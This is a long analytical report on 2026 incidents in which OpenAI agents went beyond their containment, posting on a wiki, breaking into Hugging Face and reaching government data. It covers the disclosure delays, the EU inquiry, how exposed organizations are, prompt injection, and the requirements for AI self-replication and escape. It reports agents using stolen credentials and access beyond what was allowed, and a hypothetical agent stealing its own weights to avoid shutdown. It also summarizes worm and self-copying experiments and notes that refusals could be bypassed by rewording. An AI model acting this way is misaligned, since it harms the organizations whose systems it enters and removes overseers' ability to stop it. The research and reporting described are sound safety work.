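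Nobody lost private data, and some reports overstate what happened. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) says the agents took control of the site, but posting on a wiki 17,000 times does not amount to controlling the computer it runs on. The posts were still a burden. At five seconds per post, a figure assumed here for illustration, a moderator would need almost 24 hours to remove them all, unless the software allowed bulk deletion.

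Agents edited the chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. A teacher who runs a small website has no security staff and may not know why strangers are posting on it. This can happen whether or not the teacher uses AI. Better controls on who can edit would help, but would also hinder the students and colleagues the wiki is for.

### How outsiders found the traces

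Most companies keep the records of visits to their computers private, so the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents looked for sites that publish such records or let visitors leave text. A group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages of DSEwiki from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The FBI queries in Vanderbilt's log helped connect the activity at the university with that on the FBI's site.

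Showing that the agents belonged to OpenAI was harder. The posting on DSEwiki stopped abruptly after visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably seen the posts and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, the day after the researchers published their report. For some of the other sites, outsiders had to rely on similarities in the agents' tasks and habits, which are weaker evidence than a company's own records.

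Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that by September 10, six separate investigations had found more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Reuters reviewed the data and said that the agents' behavior did not amount to hacking. The security company Asymmetric Security has compiled a longer list of 55 organizations, about half the number that OpenAI had notified by late September. Some organizations on Asymmetric's list may not be among those OpenAI notified.

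This kind of search is much better at finding unwanted posts than break-ins. Anyone can see what an agent posts on a public wiki, but an agent that enters a government database leaves its traces in a log that only the government can read. The access to the bushfire data became known through OpenAI's notices, not public traces. Dormant sites are also easier to check than busy ones, since 17,000 posts are hard to miss on a wiki that normally gets two edits a year. Outsiders would therefore have found mostly mild activity even if serious intrusions had been fairly common, so their results can't settle whether Stamos is right about the agents' activity as a whole.

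OpenAI's records don't have this gap, because they show what the agents did as well as what they left behind. But outsiders can't search them freely. OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood Research's review, which covered only July 7 to July 13 and so left out the wiki posts of May and June. The researchers did get access to the agents' written reasoning for that week, which public logs don't contain.

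### When the victims found out

Victims learned of an agent's visit days to months after it happened. Hugging Face learned soonest because it noticed the break-in itself, though it did not know which model was responsible when it announced the incident on July 16. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An internal alarm on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to files that contained Hugging Face login details. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up. The companies then realized that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on July 21. Without the files, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source, or might never have identified it.

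OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack, but none of the warnings reached the targets. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed the tests on July 7, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

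The delay was much longer for the Australian bodies. The agents got into the Medicare portal in June, and Australia learned of it from an email months later. OpenAI discovered the access to the New South Wales data on September 29, then informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, after a 48-hour review. By then, the activity was more than three months old. If the agents had found a password that still worked, someone else could have been using it all that time.

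DSEwiki's moderators knew about the posts by June, but the public didn't learn who was behind them until September. OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behavior by its models. The researchers' account of the visits from OpenAI's addresses suggests that someone at the company knew much earlier. The delay in Australia may have happened because it is hard to find an incident among a huge number of records, but that can't explain a delay after the company had found one.

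### A review that few others could afford

Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. At the start of October, the company expected the search to take months. It had also introduced new measures to prevent similar problems or catch them early, and said that its models had lacked ideal restrictions in some past cases.

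The number of known cases will probably rise. On July 28, OpenAI reported a small number of cases in which models had used exposed login details on outside services. Two months later, it had sent more than 100 notices, though these covered a wider range of behavior. The New South Wales case was discovered after that count.

The search costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or over $50 million for 100 days. A very large developer can afford that, but a small company whose agents did the same probably could not, so its victims might never receive a notice.

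### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Union may be the first to test whether a developer breaks the law when its agents trespass during research. In September, OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki with EU regulators. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' intrusions.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the two companies as early as December 2026, but could wait until January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, also quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

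KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the answers on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, which ones affected European businesses, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. OpenAI may be unable to answer the first question fully while it is still searching its records.

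The main legal difficulty is that the EU's AI Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If the exemption fully covered such models, the law might not apply to the most serious incident so far. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and to report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the intrusions as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the break-in, so the company can't attribute the incident solely to an experimental model.

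The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine would give developers a reason to contain their agents, but it would not compensate a hacked organization.

Schneier asked why OpenAI did not face charges in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to the conviction of its creator, Robert Morris. The comparison is imperfect because Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. A prosecutor would have to show that someone intended the unauthorized access. The European rules on assessing risks don't depend on such intent, so they may be easier to apply to an agent that nobody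 told to attack.

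## How exposed organizations without AI are, and what protects them

About four in five US businesses reported no use of AI in spring 2026. In the few available comparisons, an organization's size and industry predict attacks better than whether it uses AI. If avoiding AI kept attackers out, businesses that use it should suffer more break-ins than similar businesses that don't, but official surveys measure both AI use and hacking and rarely link the two.

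### How many businesses use AI

In the survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of businesses in early May reported using AI in at least one function in the past two weeks. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found a rate of 35% in June, up from about 12% in September 2023. The British figure is higher partly because it leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less.

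| Businesses using AI | United States, May 2026 | United Kingdom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 19.8% | 35% (10 or more employees) |
| Smallest businesses | Under 20% (up to 4 employees) | 28% (up to 9 employees) |
| 250 or more employees | 37% | 49% |
| Information and communication | 39.7% | 58% |

AI use varies as much by industry as by business size. About a third of US finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with about 14% of US retailers and 13% of British construction businesses. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the US survey up to August and finds much the same pattern by size. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These surveys cover businesses, so they are little help in judging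 how many public hospitals or government departments use AI.

Employees at some non-adopters use more AI than their managers report. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of US firms using AI at 18% around the same time. Much of the difference arises because large firms employ more people, and weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. But the paper also found that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. These workers can create risks that a company policy against AI was meant to prevent, for example by pasting a customer list into a chatbot.

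A business that has adopted AI may also use it very little. Only 10% of the British businesses that use AI told the ONS they used it extensively. A yes-or-no question about adoption puts a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot in the same group as a bank whose AI agents can open customer accounts.

### Whether AI users report more attacks

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's science and technology department, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted some AI tools, and 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Both rates rose with business size, to 39% and 65% among medium businesses and 45% and 69% among large ones.

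Business size alone could produce this pattern, so it does not show that using AI attracts hackers. Suppose there are 1,000 small businesses, of which 20% use AI and 42% report attacks, and 1,000 large ones, of which 45% use AI and 69% report attacks. Suppose also that using AI makes no difference to the attack rate within either group. About 61% of the AI users would still report attacks, compared with 53% of the others, because a larger share of the AI users are large businesses.

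The comparison between industries is no clearer. Information and communication businesses use the most AI and are the most likely to report an attack (63%). Construction uses very little AI, yet 45% of its businesses reported an attack, slightly more than the average. The rate was 49% in utilities and production, and 33% in health and social care, although the health figure comes from only 101 businesses and could easily be off by nine points either way.

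These figures also count many attacks that failed. Phishing reached 38% of businesses, and about half of the businesses that reported any attack experienced only phishing. Only 3% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing, and about 1% said an outsider had gotten into their files or networks. Large businesses have more employees to receive a fraudulent email and more security staff to record it, so they would report more attacks even if criminals targeted all businesses equally.

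DSIT's published tables don't separate businesses that use AI from those that don't. The department could compare the two groups using the answers it already has, but with a sample of this size it could reliably detect a difference in reported attacks only if it were at least seven or eight percentage points. For actual intrusions, it would have only about 20 cases to compare.

Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, combined two surveys of 8,377 Canadian firms. After accounting for size, industry and dozens of other characteristics, they estimated that firms using AI were 3.8 percentage points less likely to report an incident than firms that did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Large firms were 5.7 points more likely to report one than small firms, and firms that kept confidential data in the cloud were 6.7 points more likely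 than those that did not. The paper's abstract says that rapid expansion of AI increases exposure to attacks, but this result does not support that claim. The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about assistants that read email or act for their users.

Research on US companies suggests that the risk of a data breach varies with how a company uses AI. *How Human-AI Decision Rights Shape Cybersecurity* (Srinivas and Zhang, 2026) used job advertisements to infer how 3,006 firms planned to use AI. Firms that let AI act by itself had a higher risk of breaches, and firms that used it to advise people had a lower one. *Disaggregating AI Disclosures* (Jun, 2026) examined companies' annual filings and found that later breaches were most strongly linked to an emphasis on AI for dealing with customers. Companies with that emphasis probably hold more customer data, which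 thieves would want even without AI. Advertisements and filings are also only rough guides to what a company has installed.

No public dataset shows whether avoiding AI makes an organization less likely to be hacked by an attacker who uses it. There is also little data on attackers' use of AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no source on attacks against large financial companies that sorted breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. It declined to estimate even whether AI-enabled attacks on these companies were increasing.

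To find out whether using AI changes an organization's risk of a break-in, a study would have to follow the same organizations for several years and record, before any break-in, which AI tools each one had and what those tools could access. It would compare organizations of similar size, industry and security. Investigators would need to establish how each attacker got in and look for signs of AI. They would also have to search for intrusions at organizations that had detected none, because those with better monitoring notice more. Suppose one business in five uses AI, and serious break-ins affect 1.5% of those businesses each year and 1% of the others. The study would need about 27,000 businesses for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

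### How attackers get in and how slowly owners respond

Data on how break-ins begin are much better. The telecommunications company Verizon compiles its Data Breach Investigations Report each year from many organizations' cases. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, exploiting a vulnerability overtook using stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. It accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on cases that Google's security consultants investigated in 2025, gives almost the same share, 32%.

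SecurityWeek reports that the flaws attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's cases were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Companies use these products for accounts, orders and shared documents, and an organization can run all of them without adopting AI.

Organizations are also taking longer to close such gaps. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), cites Verizon data showing that organizations needed 43 days to fix a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before. The typical organization also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploited flaws more on this backlog than on AI.

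The organizations in Verizon's data had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Many organizations evidently don't finish even the most urgent repairs.

Fast updates would not always have helped. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's average time from disclosure to attack as minus seven days, so attacks began, on average, a week before the flaw became public or a fix came out. This average can hide a lot of variation. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be minus seven, but an owner who installed fixes within two days would have been safe from nine of the ten.

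Detection is too slow to make up for the delay. In Mandiant's cases, intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11, and about a third of victims learned of the break-in from someone else. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through several parts of Hugging Face's network.

All these figures describe attacks before the end of 2025, so they don't measure how Mythos or its successors have changed the danger. They show how exposed organizations already were when those models arrived. In DSIT's survey, 73% of large businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, but only 34% of all businesses did. Small businesses are less likely to use AI and also less likely to update quickly. Their caution about AI didn't cause the slow updates, but it doesn't offset the risk those updates create.

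Figures on equipment its maker no longer supports are much harder to find. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines relied on software too old to meet Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security standard. The attackers who targeted Thailand's Finance Ministry had prepared an exploit for a web server from 2003, so at least some attackers expect to find such systems.

### NotPetya

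Cyberattacks harmed bystanders long before AI could hack. On June 27, 2017, a destructive program later called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, and sent customers the malicious code as an ordinary update.

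Once inside a network, NotPetya exploited flaws in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. NotPetya also collected passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others, so a single computer without the fix could infect computers that had it. It then scrambled the computer's data and demanded a ransom, but the attackers had no working way to restore the data.

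Many victims' only connection to the conflict between Russia and Ukraine was an office or a business partner in Ukraine. They included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, FedEx's European delivery business and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, and Maersk estimated its own losses at $250 million to $300 million. *Pirates Without Borders* (Crosignani et al., 2023) found that the harm spread to the victims' customers and grew to about four times the initial fall in profits.

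NotPetya involved no AI. It followed fixed rules and tried every machine it could reach. The case supports the claim that an organization can be harmed by a technology it never chose, but it also makes it harder to blame AI for the next such outbreak, since some of the harm could have happened without it.

AI might make an outbreak easier to start. NotPetya's makers depended on exploits that a government agency had developed and then lost, whereas Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a flaw in FreeBSD's file sharing within several hours. But NotPetya did so much damage because it arrived through a trusted supplier and because the same set of passwords worked on thousands of machines. An owner can address both problems without using AI.

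### Ordinary defenses

Most measures that would have limited NotPetya also work against an AI agent, because they don't depend on who gives the commands. DSIT's survey shows how many British businesses have some of these measures.

| Measure | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |
| Two-factor sign-in required somewhere | 47% | 90% |
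| Backups of some kind | 88% | 90% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 91% |
| Checks on risks from suppliers | 16% | 51% |

Two-factor sign-in requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It would probably have stopped the attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls by trying common passwords. It is less useful against someone who exploits a flaw in the login page itself, or who calls an employee and asks for the code. Voice phishing was the second most common way attackers got in, according to the executive edition of Mandiant (2026).

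Separating the office network from the water controls would have given the Monterrey utility a barrier besides a password. But keeping them separate takes continual work, because suppliers ask for remote connections and engineers add shortcuts that nobody remembers to remove.

Backups protect against ransomware only if the intruder can't destroy them too. Maersk kept copies of its central account system on servers around the world, but the servers constantly updated each other and NotPetya wiped nearly all of them. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that one copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Keeping a backup disconnected from the network gives it the same protection. DSIT's figure of 88% includes copies in the cloud, which an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to delete.

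If everything else fails, staff may be able to work by hand. Some US water utilities did so after the attacks of July 2026. This requires valves that people can turn, employees who remember how to run the system manually, and enough of those employees to cover every site. A hospital can manage with paper records for a few days, but it would have to postpone much of its work if the outage lasted weeks.

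Removing a network connection or keeping a backup offline works as well against a fast AI attacker as against a slow one, but monitoring helps only if someone responds in time. Small organizations without night staff would therefore do well to start with measures that don't need anyone to react. Many already pay someone else to watch their systems. In DSIT's survey, 44% of businesses in the smallest size group had an outside security provider, which might use AI even if its customers do not.

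Survey data are poor evidence of whether these protections work. In the Canadian study, no single protective measure, such as antivirus software or network security, was significantly linked to fewer incidents. Firms often buy protection after an attack, and firms with better tools notice more attacks, so effective measures can look useless or even harmful. Tests on practice networks, such as AISI's network with basic defenses, are better evidence.

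### Fixes from suppliers and equipment that gets none

A hospital without AI can still benefit when its suppliers use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US companies that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, to about 36 more per company per month than before. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, whereas the extra discoveries overwhelmed some open-source volunteers.

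Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures had helped attackers. The share of these companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same, so their customers faced as many exploited flaws as before. The result is good evidence against the fear that more disclosure would mean more attacks, but weaker evidence that customers have become safer, partly because Mosk could not see when anyone installed the fixes.

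Customers of other software makers may have gained indirectly. Independent researchers who look for flaws for rewards had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the favored companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Owners of Huawei or Lenovo equipment probably benefited from some of that work, but Huawei and Lenovo could not use the model themselves.

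Owners of equipment that manufacturers no longer support get no fixes, and fixes for newer models can put them at greater risk. Manufacturers often reuse code, so a flaw in this year's controller may also be in a model that went out of support ten years ago. Attackers can then study the new controller's fix to learn how to break into the older model.

Suppliers occasionally fix products they no longer support. In May 2017, during the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, Microsoft released a fix for Windows XP, three years after it had stopped supporting the system for ordinary customers. A waterworks can't count on that, especially if the company that made its controller no longer exists. It can disconnect the controller from the network, put a newer device in front of it that lets through only the messages it needs, or replace it. Replacing it may be safest, but a small utility might have to save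 for years to afford a new one.

### Weaknesses that AI tools add

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI tool will read. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stretch of text and can't reliably tell instructions from information.

The harm depends on what the tool can do. Suppose an assistant can search a clerk's mailbox, read messages from strangers and send email. An attacker could email the clerk a hidden instruction telling the assistant to find recent invoices and forward them. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. An assistant that drafts replies but can't send them or contact other websites can't pass the invoices to the attacker, though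 it may still give its user bad information.

This fits Srinivas and Zhang's finding that AI that acts on its own is associated with more breaches than AI that only advises. One small business in utilities and production told DSIT that its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. If the chatbot can't access customer records or internal systems, an attacker who fools it gains very little.

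An organization that adopts AI products also takes on their suppliers. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that the attackers collected login details from thousands of organizations before anyone noticed. NotPetya spread in a similar way, through a tax program. Organizations that didn't run LiteLLM avoided the direct danger, but their suppliers might have been using it.

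In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, more than 20% of organizations in a global study reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, which gives a rough idea of how common such attacks are. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes this figure as a share of all breaches, up from 13% a year earlier. On that reading, it doesn't mean that a fifth of AI users were hacked, and not using AI could have prevented at most about a fifth of the breaches, or fewer if the attackers had other ways in.

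IBM found that faulty connections between programs and badly configured cloud services each accounted for 27% of the AI-related breaches. IBM sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its findings suggest that many of these organizations had ordinary security problems in their AI systems. Among British businesses using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had any security practices for it, and 31% had no plans to introduce them.

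### When a victim needs AI

An organization that avoids these weaknesses by not using AI is at a disadvantage if it later needs AI to deal with an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours to read them. The company used AI to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company said it would normally take days.

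According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the commercial models that blocked this work were Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting an attacker's commands from an attacker. Running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in-house avoided these blocks and also kept the stolen login details in the attacker's records from leaving the company.

Rules against open-weight models might slow some criminals, but they would also have removed the tool that Hugging Face turned to. The company advised defenders to choose a capable model, check it and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. It did not conclude that developers should drop their safeguards.

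Few hospitals or waterworks have the computers or staff to follow that advice. They could hire investigators who do, or ask a security provider to arrange access to a model in advance. Mosk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer less restricted models to vetted security professionals. This would help a security provider more than a clerk who applies during an emergency.

A company may need AI to investigate an attack without needing it to survive. Hugging Face cut off its intruders, replaced passwords and rebuilt machines, and a company without AI can do the same. It might take longer to learn which passwords the intruder had copied, so it would have to replace every one that might have been exposed. That may be a weekend's work for a small utility with a few dozen accounts. A hospital group with thousands of accounts and connected devices would have much more reason to arrange help beforehand.

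## Whether a break-in leads to loss of control

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its network, but only OpenAI could stop the models, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off. A break-in leads to loss of control only if switching the models off stops working.

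### Four outcomes

People use "rogue AI" for anything from an agent that ignores a restriction to machines that overthrow a government. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates break-ins and breakouts, which have happened, from full escape and insider infiltration, which were still hypothetical in October 2026. In a breakout, an AI leaves an environment meant to contain it.

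The table sorts the possibilities by who can still stop the AI.

| Outcome | Who can stop the AI | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior: an agent does something unauthorized | Its developer or user | Many real cases |
| Misuse: people use AI to seize other people's systems | The attackers, and sometimes the developer | Many real cases |
| Escape: a model keeps running on machines its developer can't reach | Whoever can find and clean every machine | Parts of it, in laboratories |
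| Takeover: AI systems hold so much infrastructure that people can't take it back | Nobody | None |

The break-ins by Claude and by OpenAI's agents were misbehavior. Nobody corrected the agents for hours or days, but the companies could stop them once they noticed.

The attacks on the Monterrey water utility and the British schools were misuse, because the attackers could still direct their AI even though the victims lost control of their computers. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about uncontrolled AI. Misuse could be catastrophic, for instance if a small group used obedient AI to seize a government, but it would not be a loss of control over the AI.

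An escape would be a loss of control, because the people responsible for the model could no longer stop it. The model doesn't have to start the escape itself. A criminal could release a program that copies itself and then be unable to stop it.

### What a model needs in order to escape

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. To keep running without its developer, it needs a copy of its weights somewhere else, computers able to run it, money or stolen resources to pay for them, and a way to survive attempts to remove it.

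An agent running on a leading closed model would find it hard to get a copy of the model's weights, because they are stored on the developer's servers and the agent normally can't read the file. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the first model to escape may be an open-weight one that is some months behind the best models.

An escape from inside an AI company would be the exception. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorized copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models, as Albeu reports. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent in a laboratory's research systems expects an evaluation to lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it makes legitimate-looking requests for extra computing power, copies its weights to outside servers with stolen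 credentials, and pays for more computers with cryptocurrency. OpenAI's agents have used stolen credentials in a real attack, but a leading model stealing its own weights remains hypothetical.

Few computers have enough memory to run a large AI model. If each of a model's parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes one byte, a billion parameters take up a gigabyte. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) experimented with a Qwen model that has 122 billion parameters. Its weights took up about 119 gigabytes, and it ran on two data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An ordinary office computer might have 16 gigabytes and no such chip. For illustration, a model with a trillion parameters would need 13 of those chips for its weights alone.

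Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so a cheap device might be able to run it. But such a model is much less capable than the ones that alarmed the software industry in 2026.

Renting the chips would be simpler than stealing them, if the model could pay. The two chips for the larger Qwen model cost $5 to $8 an hour in May 2026, and an older chip that could run a smaller Qwen model cost $1 to $2. Cloud companies usually ask for a payment method and sometimes proof of identity.

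One informal experiment gives an idea of what an agent might earn. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports that a developer told several leading models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. Gemini 4 Neon opened a cryptocurrency wallet, set up about 40 sub-agents and entered online contests, winning around $5 in 30 hours. That would pay for the cheaper chip for 5 to 10 minutes of every hour. A stolen cloud account would have been worth far more to the agent. It stopped when the developer cut its connections to the internet and the cloud.

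### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, splits self-copying into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, running the model on them, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access.

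Success on separate tasks is weak evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence. If the stages were independent, a model that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would pass all four in only 13% of attempts. The tasks were also simplified, and AISI judged that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The tasks in a second benchmark, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), were even less demanding. Eight models were each given five small tasks, such as copying their own program file, scheduling a program to restart, or placing a copy in a neighboring test environment. They passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. None of the tasks involved getting money or computing power, which the researchers consider central to lasting for long. The overall score isn't very informative either, because it rewards speed and efficiency so heavily that a model that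 passed two tasks tied for first place with one that passed all five.

### Hacking and copying together

Air and his or her colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, joined the stages together in May 2026.

An agent received one prompt telling it to break into a server, find login details there, install a copy of a model with its supporting software, and start it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses.

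| Model doing the work | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's weights | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's weights | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's weights | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's weights | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's weights | 12 of 36 (33%) |
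| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The figures exclude runs in which the model refused. This exclusion matters most for the larger Qwen model, which refused in 77 of 124 runs, though rewording the request could get around its refusals. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, so their results measure only how well they could install a different model.

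Breaking in was easier than getting a working copy to run. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a working copy running in only two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and produced six working copies. Most of Opus 4.6's improvement over these models came after the break-in, in moving a very large file and making it run on an unfamiliar machine.

Air and colleagues then used successful copies of the larger Qwen model as attackers. These copies produced a working copy of themselves in 9% of runs, and the next generation did so in 6%. With one attempt at each stage, the chance of succeeding at all three would be about one in 1,000. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6 model spread from one machine to three others, across four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first prompt.

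The researchers had set up every machine in that chain with the right chips and a known address. On the open internet, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers that could run the model, which Air and colleagues think would probably be the main bottleneck. Their results are strong evidence that a model can complete the sequence, but only weak evidence of how far it would spread.

### Worms and television boxes

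A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but the worm built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. It runs the model on infected computers that are powerful enough and uses other machines to extend its reach. Because the worm runs on stolen computing power, each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra, and no AI company can cut off its access to the model.

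In 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm also used public security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training data ended, so a flaw being newer than the training data did not protect an owner who was slow to install the fix. However, the researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and did not try to hide the worm. Separating networks, changing passwords and installing fixes would still stop it from spreading.

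In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could run on much weaker internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-copying but made mistakes when combining them. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that 15 television boxes together could run a fairly large model, though slowly.

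GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole sequence, and it is too large for devices like these. The researchers had removed some security barriers from the tests it completed, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. None of these experiments tested a model on real household devices.

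At present, the models best able to escape need scarce machines, and the models that fit on common machines are not yet good enough to escape. Both limits are easing. Even so, Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both used to list self-copying among the abilities that called for stronger safeguards, but that neither company now has a policy of holding back a release because of it.

### Whether a model would try

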